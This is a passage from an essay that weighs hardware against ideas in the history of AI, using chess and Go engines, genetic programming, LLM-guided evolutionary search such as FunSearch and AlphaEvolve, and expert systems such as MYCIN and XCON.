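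Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reviewed these and five later experiments and concluded that none had enough games per match to measure the gain reliably. A typical score of 16 out of 20 for the deeper copy corresponds to a lead of about 240 rating points, but by Heinz's formula the true lead could be as low as about 90 or more than 600.

Heinz therefore ran 14,650 games between copies of Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time.

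| Depths compared (plies) | Games | Deeper copy won | Drawn | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | 3,000 | 56% | 31% | 159 |
| 7 and 6 | 3,000 | 55% | 36% | 169 |
| 8 and 7 | 3,000 | 49% | 40% | 137 |
| 9 and 8 | 2,500 | 44% | 45% | 118 |
| 10 and 9 | 1,050 | 41% | 48% | 112 |
| 11 and 10 | 1,050 | 38% | 51% | 101 |
| 12 and 11 | 1,050 | 36% | 52% | 84 |

The copy that searched deeper lost about 11% of its games at almost every depth, but as depth increased it won fewer games and drew more. Heinz found with 95% confidence that the gains from deeper search were smaller at 9 to 12 plies than at 6 to 8. Haworth recalculated the statistics and found the evidence stronger than Heinz had claimed.

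Chess programs kept finding different moves as they searched deeper. In 1997 Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn ran the program Crafty on 347 test positions and found that each extra ply between 9 and 14 still changed its choice in about 15% to 17% of them. The new moves were presumably better, but by smaller margins as depth increased.

### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in their May 1997 match. In *Deep Blue*, IBM gives the machine's speed as 200 million positions a second, while Murray Campbell, one of its designers, gives a range of 100 to 200 million. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, rates each of its 480 special chess chips at 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so together they could have examined about a billion a second. Most of that speed went unused, probably because it is hard to divide an alpha-beta search among many processors without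 wasting work. IBM also gives a speed of 11.38 billion FLOP/s, but this is a poor measure of the machine's chess ability because the chess chips did most of the computing.

Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in the three minutes that a tournament move takes on average. With perfect pruning, that is enough to search about 13 plies. In a 2005 interview, Ken Thompson recalled a rough calculation from the early 1980s that correctly predicted that a program searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title.

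After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov by 4 points to 2 in 1996, its team doubled the machine's speed and built much more chess knowledge into the hardware, Campbell told AI Business for *25 Years Ago Today*. When planning the machine, the team had estimated that a tenfold increase in speed would add 200 rating points, so a doubling would add about 60. The 1996 score corresponds to a deficit of 120 points. Halving that would have raised Deep Blue's expected score in 1997 from 2 points to about 2.5, and it scored 3.5. Six games are too few to prove that the extra knowledge made the difference, but the team evidently did not rely on speed alone.

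### Dividing the credit between hardware and software

Estimates of hardware's share of chess progress range from under a third to nearly nine-tenths. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. She attributed roughly half of the gain to hardware but called the estimates very noisy. In one of her examples, the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its tests in 2008 to a computer with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and ratings rose by only 120 points on average.

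Thompson, Ge and Manso's estimate of the hardware share is much higher. They collected 31 programs from 1957 to 2019, a period in which the computing power used grew about 100 million times. A tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points, or 73 per doubling, and computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength. They attribute the remaining 12% to better algorithms and other factors.

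But hardware and software improved together over those sixty years. A program from 1990 had a faster computer than one from 1970 and also better rules for choosing which moves to examine, so a comparison based only on computing power attributes both improvements to hardware. According to the study, engineers have shown by experiment that more computing power improves results, but this doesn't establish by how much.

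A cleaner method is to move programs between computers. Paul Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed two tests. The first measures how little computing power a new program needs to match an old program running on the old computer. The second measures how much extra computing power an old program needs to match a new program running on the new computer. The results can differ because programmers adapt their programs to the computers they have.

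In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs of the 2010s, could examine, then estimated which old computers could have examined that many. He concluded that it would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 486 computer from 1994. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), he measured Stockfish's speed on old processors more directly and moved the date to 1997. Desktop computers running the programs of their own time did not reach that level until about 2006.

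The table gives four of Hippke's measurements. Each row has a sixteenth of the computing power of the row above, or four halvings.

| Positions examined per move | Stockfish 8's rating | Loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | – |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 899 |

Doubling computing speed added about 225 rating points on the slowest computers and 24 on the fastest. Stockfish 8 passes Kasparov's rating at roughly 80,000 positions per move, about 1/400,000 as many as Deep Blue could examine. The comparison is loose because the two programs do different amounts of work on each position and computer rating lists do not match human ratings exactly. Even so, software improvements since 1997 added about as much playing strength as IBM's supercomputer did.

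Programmers in the 1990s might not have been able to develop Stockfish, even though it can run on their computers. Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games. If a game takes a minute on one core, a 16-core processor from 2021 plays 1,000 of them in about an hour. By Hippke's measurements, Stockfish runs about 560 times slower on a good home computer from 1999, so the same test would take more than three weeks. Programmers of the time could have used shorter games or more computers, but finding many small improvements this way would have been very slow. The later software is therefore partly a product of later hardware, which is consistent with the "compute behind the ideas" claim.

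For the second test, Hippke first set Rebel 6.0, a strong program of the 1990s, against the latest Stockfish on a modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the match couldn't measure how much weaker Rebel was. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) he instead compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The old version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the new one, but good home processors had become only eight times faster. The eightfold gain closed 189 points of the gap, which is 50% of the difference on an independent rating list, or 30% in Stockfish's tests against itself, which exaggerate gains. All of Hippke's games were very fast, so hardware's share might differ at tournament speed.

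### Go before and after 2006

Go needs four doublings per ply and chess needs 2.6, a difference too small to explain why Go programs lagged so far behind. A computer with Deep Blue's speed could have searched nearly nine plies of Go with perfect pruning. But alpha-beta search needs a way to score the positions where it stops, and nobody had a good one for Go. A chess player with an extra rook is usually winning, while a large group of stones in Go may be worthless because the opponent can capture it thirty moves later.

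Work on Go programs began around 1970. From the late 1980s until 2000, the winner of a yearly computer tournament, the Ing Cup, played strong teenagers with a handicap, meaning that the program placed some stones before the game began. In one year the smallest handicap with which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13, and during another three years it did not fall. Grace estimates the progress at a bit under one stone a year.

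In 2006 programmers found a way to do without the score. Monte Carlo tree search plays many random games from the current position to the end, where counting the territory is easy, and prefers moves that lead to more wins. The program does not divide its random games equally between the moves. In the common version, it next tries the move with the highest value of

w/n + c × √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of random games that began with this move, w is the number of those it won, N is the total number of games so far and c is a constant. Suppose N is 100 and c is 1. A move with 30 wins in 50 games gets 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90, and one with 3 wins in 10 gets 0.30 + 0.68 = 0.98, so the program tries the second move again. If that move keeps losing, its bonus shrinks and the program returns to the first. The program applies the same rule to the replies, so the search gradually concentrates on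 the best lines for both sides.

With this method, programs soon reached the level of an advanced amateur on a small 9-by-9 board. On the full board, Zen, a leading program, gained close to one amateur grade a year from 2009 to 2013. Extra computing power now produced measurable gains. Grace reports two studies in which doubling the number of random games added about 100 Elo points in the middle of the range, enough to win about 65% of games against the program with half the computing power, and less at the top. The 100-point gain is close to what Belle had gained in chess.

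Grace suggests that hardware accounted for about half of all progress in Go over three decades. But her figures for the gain from doubling computing power come from programs that used Monte Carlo tree search, and I know of no similar measurement for the hand-written programs before them. Doublings probably helped those programs much less, because a program that misjudges positions gains little from examining more of them. Early ratings are also poor evidence, because Go programs seldom played in human tournaments.

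The record since 1990 fits this explanation. Thompson, Ge and Manso found that a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 246 points in Go, almost the same as in chess, but that computing power accounted for only 49% of the variation in Go strength. Go programs with similar computing power differed in strength much more than chess programs did, as one would expect if the method changed partway through.

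Monte Carlo tree search could probably have come earlier. If a random game takes 300 moves and each move takes 500 instructions, a 500-MIPS desktop computer of 1998 could play 600,000 random games in three minutes. In one of the studies Grace reports, the stronger program started with only 64 random games per move. A 1-MIPS computer of 1990 could have played about 1,200 in three minutes, though a program that weak might not have impressed anyone. So ordinary computers were fast enough to show the idea's worth perhaps eight years before it appeared.

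### AlphaGo

In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1 in 2016. It combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks that suggested promising moves and estimated the chance of winning from a position. The networks learned both skills from examples, which gave Go programs the scoring method they had lacked.

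By Thompson, Ge and Manso's rough count, AlphaGo also had about 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue, a factor of 100 from better chips and 75 from using more of them. It is hard to say how much of this AlphaGo needed, since its networks had already taken a great deal of computing power to train. But a chess-style program without a good way to score positions could not have beaten Lee on the same machines.

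Chess therefore supports the view that compute limits progress once the method is right, although better software was worth about ten years of hardware. In the terms of the substitution formula, software and hardware replaced each other fairly well. Go supports the view that compute does little while a necessary idea is missing, because before 2006 extra speed could not substitute for the missing scoring method.

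Chess programmers also had graphs of playing strength against computing power, a kind of graph that Gwern could not recall for neural networks. James Gillogly and Monty Newborn made such graphs as early as 1978. With them, IBM's engineers could forecast roughly how fast a machine they needed before they built it, and a sponsor could see why the next machine was worth paying for.

### Computing before the game instead of during it

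Deep Blue did nearly all its calculation during the game, but a program that learns can do much of it in advance. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how well training compute substitutes for compute used during play. He used AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learns by playing against itself, and trained many versions on different board sizes of Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Each tenfold increase in training compute let him cut the compute used during play by a similar factor without losing strength. Training happens only once, so the substitution reduces total compute for a program that plays often.

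An old computer could have run a program like AlphaZero but not trained it, as with small language models. Hippke estimated that Leela Chess Zero, a similar program, would reach a rating of about 3,000 on a 200-megahertz Pentium, although Stockfish 8 needed only half the computing power to reach that rating.

Jones also found that the compute needed for a given strength grew exponentially with board size, and that results on small boards predicted results on larger ones well. For games like Hex, a researcher with a slow computer could therefore have learned much about what a fast one would achieve. This weakens the claim that good ideas had to wait for large machines, though Jones, unlike earlier researchers, already knew which method to test.

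### Whether chess mastery was progress towards general AI

Researchers first took up chess because they thought a program that played well would teach them how people think. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, writes that the work became a quest to get the most power out of hardware and software, with success measured by beating the best human players. McCarthy regarded this as a failure, while Sutton, in *The Bitter Lesson*, counted it as a success for general methods.

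Sutton is right that search is general, since it works on any problem with clear rules and a way to score the results. But Deep Blue also depended on chess knowledge that its designers built into its chips, and the same approach had already failed in Go. Its success at chess therefore shows that faster hardware could produce expert performance on one well-defined problem, not that it would have produced general intelligence.

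AlphaZero is arguably more general, because the same learning method mastered chess and Go from their rules alone. It still needed exact rules and a clear winner, and it could generate its own training examples by playing millions of practice games, which took only computing time. Few problems outside games meet these conditions, and for the rest, faster computers could not supply the missing examples.

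## Genetic programming on ever larger computers

Genetic programming searches through computer programs by evolving them, much as a chess program searches through moves, and it works on any problem whose solutions a computer can score. John Koza, its leading developer, argued in a 1992 book that virtually every problem in AI can be recast as a search for a program. If he was right, and evolution can carry out the search, AI needed little except faster machines. Koza's group used the method on a series of computers whose speed rose about 14,000-fold, so the group's results are a good test of the "compute alone" claim.

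Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, notes that Alan Turing listed "genetical or evolutionary search" as one route to machine intelligence in 1948. In 1975 John Holland added to this idea a population of competing candidates and the recombination of parents.

### How programs breed

A run starts with a population of random programs, often hundreds or thousands, built from operations the user has chosen. The computer runs and scores every program, then picks parents, favouring the better programs. It fills the next generation by copying some parents, making random changes to others (mutation) and swapping parts between pairs (crossover). The cycle repeats until a program solves the problem or the user gives up.

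Suppose the target is the formula x² + x + 1, and the score is the total error at x = 0, 1 and 2, where the right answers are 1, 3 and 7. The programs x × x + 3 and (x + 1) × 2 both have an error of 3. If crossover swaps the 3 in the first program with the (x + 1) in the second, the offspring are x × x + (x + 1), which is exactly right, and 3 × 2, which has an error of 9. The swap involves no algebra, so finding the right formula this way depends on luck in choosing where to cut.

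### The cost of one solution

Koza measured the difficulty of a problem by the number of programs a computer must score to solve it. A run with M programs that continues to generation i scores M × (i + 1) of them, because the random programs count as generation 0. Many runs fail, so the user has to repeat them. If each run succeeds with probability P, all of R runs fail with probability (1 − P)^R. To have a probability z of at least one success, the user needs

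R = ln(1 − z) / ln(1 − P), rounded up,

and the computational effort is I = M × (i + 1) × R.

With 500 programs, 50 generations after the first, a 10% success rate and a target of 99%, R is 4.605 / 0.105 = 43.7, which rounds up to 44. The effort is 500 × 51 × 44, or about 1.1 million evaluations. These take 19 minutes at a thousandth of a second each, but 130 days if each requires a ten-second simulation of an electrical circuit.

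The effort figure depends heavily on P, which researchers estimate by counting successes in a limited number of runs. Five successes in 50 runs give the 10% used here, but chance could easily have produced three or seven, which would put the effort at 1.9 million or 0.8 million. *An Empirical Study on the Accuracy of Computational Effort in Genetic Programming* (Barrero, R-Moreno and colleagues, 2011) examines this measure.

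Effort can rise steeply with the size of the problem. A standard test is to evolve a program that reports whether an even number of its input bits are 1. *Experimental Results and Analysis*, a chapter on a variant called enzyme genetic programming, gives an effort of 79,000 for three bits and at best 1.8 million for four, about 23 times as much, although the populations differed in size. This is a small case of the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill warned about. In the early 1990s Koza found a partial remedy in method rather than hardware, which was to let programs evolve reusable subroutines.

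### From a LISP machine to 1,000 Pentiums

Koza called a result "human-competitive" if it met any of eight criteria, such as matching a patented invention, equaling a result that a scientific journal had published as new, or being competitive in a contest against people or human-written programs. By 2010 he had counted 76 such results, 28 of which his group had produced by 2002. The table shows how those 28 were spread over his machines.

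| Computer | Years | Speed, relative to the first | Human-competitive results | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 | Toy problems |
| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 | Patterns in one-dimensional data |
| 64-processor Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 | Mostly circuits that match 20th-century patents |
| 70 Alpha processors | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 | Circuits including their physical layout |
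| 1,000 Pentium II processors | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 | Circuits that match patents issued after 2000 |

A run on the Pentium cluster usually took a few days. In 2002 the group let one continue for almost 29 days, and it produced two new designs for industrial controllers, for which Koza and his colleagues obtained a US patent. Counting that run, Koza put the total increase in compute at about 130,000-fold. He was less careful in Computerwoche's *Software that learns by doing*, where he gave the increase since the late 1980s as a million-fold.

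*Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence*, an earlier summary of his work, said the results improved "in synchrony with" five tenfold increases in computer time. By 2010 he claimed only that the two were "broadly correlated", which is closer to what the table supports. The Pentium cluster was 68 times faster than the Parsytec and produced the same number of results, though in about two years instead of five. The Alpha machine was seven times faster than the Parsytec and produced two. The number of results therefore did not follow speed closely. Koza's claim depends on the results getting harder, which is a matter of judgement.

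Koza's methods also improved over those fifteen years, as chess programs did. He does not report running his 1992 program on the 1,000 Pentiums, which would have separated the effect of better methods from that of more computing power. The table also leaves out problems that his group tried and failed to solve.

### Who judged the results, and who set the problems

Koza wrote the criteria and compiled the list, but some of the evidence came from outsiders. The US Patent Office granted the controller patent, and an evolved soccer program finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written teams at the 1998 RoboCup contest. Some of the other criteria were generous enough that a 1996 result could qualify by rediscovering a filter circuit George Campbell had patented in 1917.

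Koza's group evolved circuits to do the same jobs as six patented circuits, and lens systems to do the same jobs as six patented lens systems. Only one design in each set infringed the corresponding patent. The other ten were different solutions, so the group had not simply built the answers into the set-up.

The problems were narrow in ways that made them easier to solve. Koza stressed that his programs started with only the basic parts that engineers use, such as capacitors, transistors and pieces of glass, and no rules for designing a filter or a lens. But each run also used a simulator, built on decades of physics and engineering, that could predict how any proposed circuit would behave. Most of the computing time went into running this simulator. The patents also supplied the specifications, so Koza knew that a solution existed.

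Partial solutions to these problems also received partial credit. In the run that rediscovered Campbell's filter, the best random circuit had just one capacitor, which filtered the signal slightly. Evolution built on that circuit, and the final one had seven rungs, each with a capacitor and an inductor. Koza expected the method to do best where the objective is clear and a good simulator exists. Holding a conversation has neither a clear objective nor a good simulator, and a computer 14,000 times faster would not have provided them.

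### Programs that grow without improving

Even with a good score to follow, evolved programs tend to fill up with code that does nothing, which researchers call bloat. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) reviews the explanation that most changes to working code make a program worse, so a program padded with useless code is more likely to have offspring that work as well as it does. The padding also makes improvement less likely, because if nine-tenths of a program has no effect, about nine in ten random changes have no effect either.

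Bloat also uses computing power directly, because longer programs take longer to run. Researchers have found that program size grows somewhat more slowly than the square of the number of generations. If it grew as the square, the total work would grow as the cube, and a computer 1,000 times faster would get through only ten times as many generations in the same time.

In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) ran genetic programming for up to 100,000 generations. He took the idea from Richard Lenski's experiment with bacteria, which were still acquiring useful mutations after 60,000 generations. Langdon's programs grew enormously but did not appear to evolve reusable building blocks. For tens or even hundreds of generations at a time, every program in the population behaved identically.

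His later work is less discouraging. *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (2019) reports that better programs usually still appeared towards the end of very long runs, in which some programs had more than 100 million parts. The returns to more computing shrank, as they did in chess, but did not quite reach zero.

Artificial-life researchers removed the fixed task, hoping that evolution would then continue indefinitely. Around 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, in which programs only copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. The ancestor program was 80 instructions long, and its descendants soon included parasites about half that length that used their neighbours' copying code. Some hosts then evolved resistance. But new kinds of behaviour became rare, and much of the later change was programs getting shorter. Ray later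 ran Tierra across many networked computers, hoping to set off a burst of complexity, but none occurred.

Avida, a similar system from the 1990s, gives programs extra processor time for carrying out logical operations. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used it in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* to study how a difficult operation evolves. The operation appeared in 23 of 50 populations when they also rewarded simpler operations, and in none of 50 when they rewarded only the difficult one. More computing time might have produced it without the simpler rewards, but adding those rewards produced it with almost no extra computation.

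### Evolution with the computers of 2017 and 2020

The best evidence that evolutionary methods had mainly lacked computing power comes from Atari video games. In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) evolved convolutional networks with about four million weights to play from the screen's pixels. Their method was very simple and did not use crossover. The computer scored 1,000 networks, kept the best 20, copied them with small random changes to the weights, and repeated. On 13 games the results were roughly comparable to those of the leading backpropagation methods, and a run took about an hour on 720 processor cores.

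Little in this method would have surprised Holland in 1975. If each core ran at three billion cycles a second, the run took about 8 quadrillion cycles. Koza's first computer would have needed ten years to run that many cycles, and his last, the Pentium cluster, about six hours. Modern processors do more work in each cycle, so a few days or weeks is a fairer estimate for the cluster. As with AlexNet, computers were too slow for the experiment until about the late 1990s, and after that it went undone mostly because nobody tried it. People also designed the network, and evolution only set its weights.

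Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) used evolution to find the learning method as well. In *AutoML-Zero*, evolution started from empty programs and combined basic mathematical operations into programs that learned to classify small images. It rediscovered the two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation, then improved on it. When training examples were scarce, the evolved programs added random noise that worked somewhat like dropout.

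This is the clearest case of compute replacing ideas, but it took a great deal of compute. Good programs could be as rare as one in a trillion. A single processor core testing 10,000 random programs a second would take about three years to find one. Evolution did much better than random search, but it still needed a large company's computers in 2020 to rediscover ideas that people had by the 1980s, and a few later ones. People had also given the search operations on whole tables of numbers and divided each program into parts for setting up, predicting and learning.

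### A language model proposes the changes

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, keeps genetic programming's population and scoring but has a language model write the new programs. The model is given two good programs and writes a similar one. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) compared this with traditional random mutation on one problem, changing only the source of the new programs.

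The problem was to build a collection of mathematical objects, called an admissible set, whose largest possible size was 3,003. With the language model, two of five runs found the full set, after about two million programs. With random mutation, no run came within 240 of 3,003, even after more than 50 million programs, and the scores had stopped rising. The researchers had tuned the random mutations so that these could in principle reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, but the researchers kept discovering operations they had left out.

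Comparing the methods by number of programs favours the language model, because it took about 1.3 seconds on a powerful GPU to propose each program, while a random change takes almost no compute. But the computer also had to run each program, which took up to 14 seconds of processor time, and the random runs tested 25 times as many. On this problem, extra compute did not make up for poor proposals.

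The language model alone was not enough either. When the researchers repeatedly asked it to improve the original program, without evolution, no run found the full set. It also failed when they removed the human-written program skeleton, which had left the model only one short function to invent. On a harder problem, finding a large set of points in eight dimensions with no three in a line, only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs reached the record size of 512.

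AlphaEvolve, the 2025 successor to FunSearch, uses stronger language models, can change hundreds of lines of code, and gives the model more information about the problem. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system needs thousands of proposals where FunSearch needed millions. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

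Compute still matters for AlphaEvolve. FunSearch needed programs that it could test within 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 hours of computing on each. Better proposals make each test more worthwhile, so compute and proposals seem to be more complements than substitutes here.

### What researchers found by 2026

Google has turned AlphaEvolve into a product. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for cloud customers, and general release followed in July 2026. Digital Today's *Google DeepMind releases one year results for AlphaEvolve* lists gains at several companies, including the payments firm Klarna, which doubled the speed at which it trains large transformers. These figures come from a seller and its customers. Mathematical results are easier to check, and they are often small. In March 2026, according to Báo Gia Lai's *AlphaEvolve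 của Google DeepMind vừa phá 5 kỷ lục về số Ramsey*, AlphaEvolve raised by one the known lower limits of each of five Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before certain patterns are unavoidable. Outside groups can use the approach too. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) builds on a free imitation of AlphaEvolve to improve results on a problem about patterns in tables.

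Other studies suggest that evolutionary search contributes less than its results imply. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that simple methods did about as well as elaborate ones on mathematical problems when both searched the same space of programs. People usually choose that space, and the choice mattered far more than the search method. Koza's results likewise depended heavily on the set-up.

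In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems, with 100 rounds of changes per run. About 30% of the lines that the language models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same line of descent. The researchers also took programs from the middle of runs and adjusted only the numbers in them, using a standard tuning method with 24 trials. On 13 of 15 programs, this matched or beat the run's final result. Language models therefore also waste a good deal of search, though in different ways from random mutation.

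Proposals may still be the scarce input outside mathematics. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) concludes that good ideas can be the bottleneck in broader scientific fields. It reports better results than evolution alone from a system that searched the literature before writing code.

### Where better proposals come from

FunSearch's comparison seems to show that Koza's generation lacked good proposals rather than compute, but the language model that makes the proposals itself took enormous amounts of compute to train. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that running one of their experiments with StarCoder, an open model, would use about 0.5% of the energy used to train the model. Training also required a vast collection of human-written programs.

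Koza could not have made that trade. His 1,000 Pentiums ran about 30 quadrillion cycles a day. At one FLOP per cycle, they would have needed about 90 years to do the 10^21 FLOP that Dynomight assumed for GPT-2, and GPT-2 was much too weak for the job. Scarce compute kept the better source of proposals out of reach, which supports the "compute behind the ideas" claim. Until about 2020, the practical way to improve the proposals was to hand-write better rules for changing programs, one problem at a time.

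## Expert systems and the cost of acquiring knowledge

Koza gave his programs as little engineering knowledge as he could, whereas the builders of expert systems interviewed specialists, wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules, and used a fairly simple program to apply the rules. Many companies adopted the method in the 1980s, after early systems had done well in chemistry, medicine and manufacturing.

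### How rules lead to a conclusion

An expert system has a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, which matches the rules against the facts of a case. In MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections and choosing drugs, the facts came from laboratory reports and from the doctor's answers to questions. Part of a consultation appears in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977), by the head of the Stanford group that built MYCIN. Slightly simplified, it goes like this:

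1. The laboratory reports that the bacteria are rod-shaped and gram-negative, meaning they do not hold a standard violet stain.
2. Rule 27 concludes, with a certainty of 0.8, that they can grow with or without oxygen.
3. Rule 37 has four conditions. The bacteria must be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and the patient must have caught the infection outside hospital. The first three hold, so the program asks the doctor about the fourth.
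4. If the doctor confirms it, Rule 37 concludes, with a certainty of 0.8, that the bacteria belong to the enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

MYCIN multiplied a rule's certainty by that of its least certain condition. If both were 0.8, the conclusion had a certainty of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. When two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties a and b, MYCIN combined them as a + b × (1 − a). Feigenbaum admitted that the scheme was ad hoc, but he thought it was more important that doctors could follow it than that it was rigorous.

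MYCIN worked backwards from a possible conclusion. It looked for rules that would establish the conclusion, then for rules that would establish their conditions, and asked the doctor only for what it could not establish this way. Other systems work forwards from the facts, repeatedly finding the rules whose conditions hold, choosing one and carrying out its action.

### Feigenbaum's bottleneck

Feigenbaum argued that an expert system's performance came mainly from the specialist's knowledge and only secondarily from its method of inference. His best evidence was PUFF, a system for diagnosing lung disease, which his group built by replacing MYCIN's rules about infections with 55 rules about lungs. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with the specialist about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how exact the match had to be. The same inference engine therefore worked in two branches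 of medicine, and nearly all the new effort went into the rules.

He called the acquisition of this knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building useful systems. Much of what specialists know is not in textbooks, and they cannot just recite it, because they are not aware of everything they know. PUFF's builders had to work through 100 cases with their specialist, who often noticed that a rule was missing or wrong only when the program produced a diagnosis he disagreed with.

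Rules also affect each other. Suppose a system rates one organism at 0.64 and another at 0.60, and a specialist adds a correct new rule that supports the second organism with a certainty of 0.2. The second organism now scores 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.68 and ranks first. The order changes in this way for every patient who meets the new rule's conditions, including patients for whom the old order was right. Someone then has to find the patients whose ranking is now wrong and adjust other rules.

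With enough work the method gave good results, at least on narrow problems. In an early evaluation of MYCIN, in 90% of the cases, most of the specialists on a panel judged its decisions to be the same as their own or equally good. This was a preliminary test outside the clinic, reported by the group that built the program, so it is weak evidence of how MYCIN would have done with real patients.

### XCON at Digital Equipment

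The best-known commercial expert system was XCON, first called R1. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers that customers could assemble from many parts, and orders often left out a cable or combined parts that did not work together. A typical system had about 90 components, according to *The Formative Years* by McDermott, who built the program at Carnegie Mellon University. XCON corrected the order and drew diagrams showing where everything should go. DEC's factories began using it in January 1980.

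KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an unsigned online history, describes how XCON's developers gathered the knowledge for its rules. An early version, built after some tutoring and reading of manuals, could handle simple orders but failed on complicated ones. Specialists could not list the exceptions in advance, but they recognised them at once when they saw a faulty diagram. Before the factory used the program, six specialists checked its output on 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each, and the developers changed the rules to correct the errors the specialists found.

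*Configuring the Computer System*, a set of University of Auckland course notes, includes an English version of one XCON rule for deciding whether a certain disk drive can go into a cabinet. The rule has 14 conditions and five actions. One condition lists five computer models to which the rule does not apply, so whenever DEC brought out a new model, somebody had to decide whether to add it. Another requires that no drive attached to a particular connection is still waiting for a place. If DEC introduced a new drive for that connection and nobody wrote a rule to place it, the old rule would stop working for every order that included the new drive.

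XCON had about 250 rules in April 1979, according to KubeDojo. *R1 And Beyond*, an account by the DEC engineer Polit, gives about 750 when DEC took delivery in 1980 and 2,500 a few years later. By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. The Auckland notes give 10,129 for September 1988, though the 1987 and 1988 counts may not cover exactly the same thing. The table applies the 1987 rate of change to every count and adds the number of pairs of rules that could in principle conflict.

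| Year | Rules | Possible pairs | Rules changing each year, at one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 250 | 31,000 | 125 |
| 1980 | 750 | 281,000 | 375 |
| About 1983 | 2,500 | 3.1 million | 1,250 |
| 1987 | 6,200 | 19 million | 3,100 |
| 1988 | 10,129 | 51 million | 5,065 |

Most pairs of rules never interact, because each rule belongs to one step of the configuration process. But even without conflicts, yearly changes limit the size of a rule collection. If a team can write or revise T rules a year, and half the collection changes every year, the collection stops growing at 2T rules, because revisions then take all the team's time.

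PUFF's 55 rules took under 20 person-weeks, or at least about 140 rules per person-year. At that rate, revising 3,100 XCON rules a year would have occupied up to 22 people, not counting any work on new rules. This is a rough guide because revising an XCON rule about computer cabinets may be much quicker or slower than writing a PUFF rule about lungs. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC first assigned XCON's maintenance to engineers, most of whom had no AI experience, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. The company later trained its maintainers with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

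XCON was still worth the effort. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year. The Auckland notes give DEC's figure of about $40 million. So expert systems could do useful work on the computers of the time, but only as long as someone kept paying for the knowledge they needed.

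### Cyc and common sense

Douglas Lenat tried to get past the bottleneck by writing down what everybody knows. In the 1970s he had built AM, a program that searched for interesting mathematical ideas. Starting from elementary set theory, it arrived at addition, multiplication and prime numbers, but it stopped finding good ideas once it had exhausted the rules of thumb he had given it. Lenat concluded that programs like it needed a broad foundation of common sense, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to supply that foundation by hand.

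Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives examples of the statements his staff entered: you have to be awake to eat, and each half of a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat points out that nobody publishes such statements, even in books for children, because any reader would find them too obvious. By 1995 the project had taken about a hundred person-years. The staff had written about a million statements by hand, and Cyc had inferred millions more from them.

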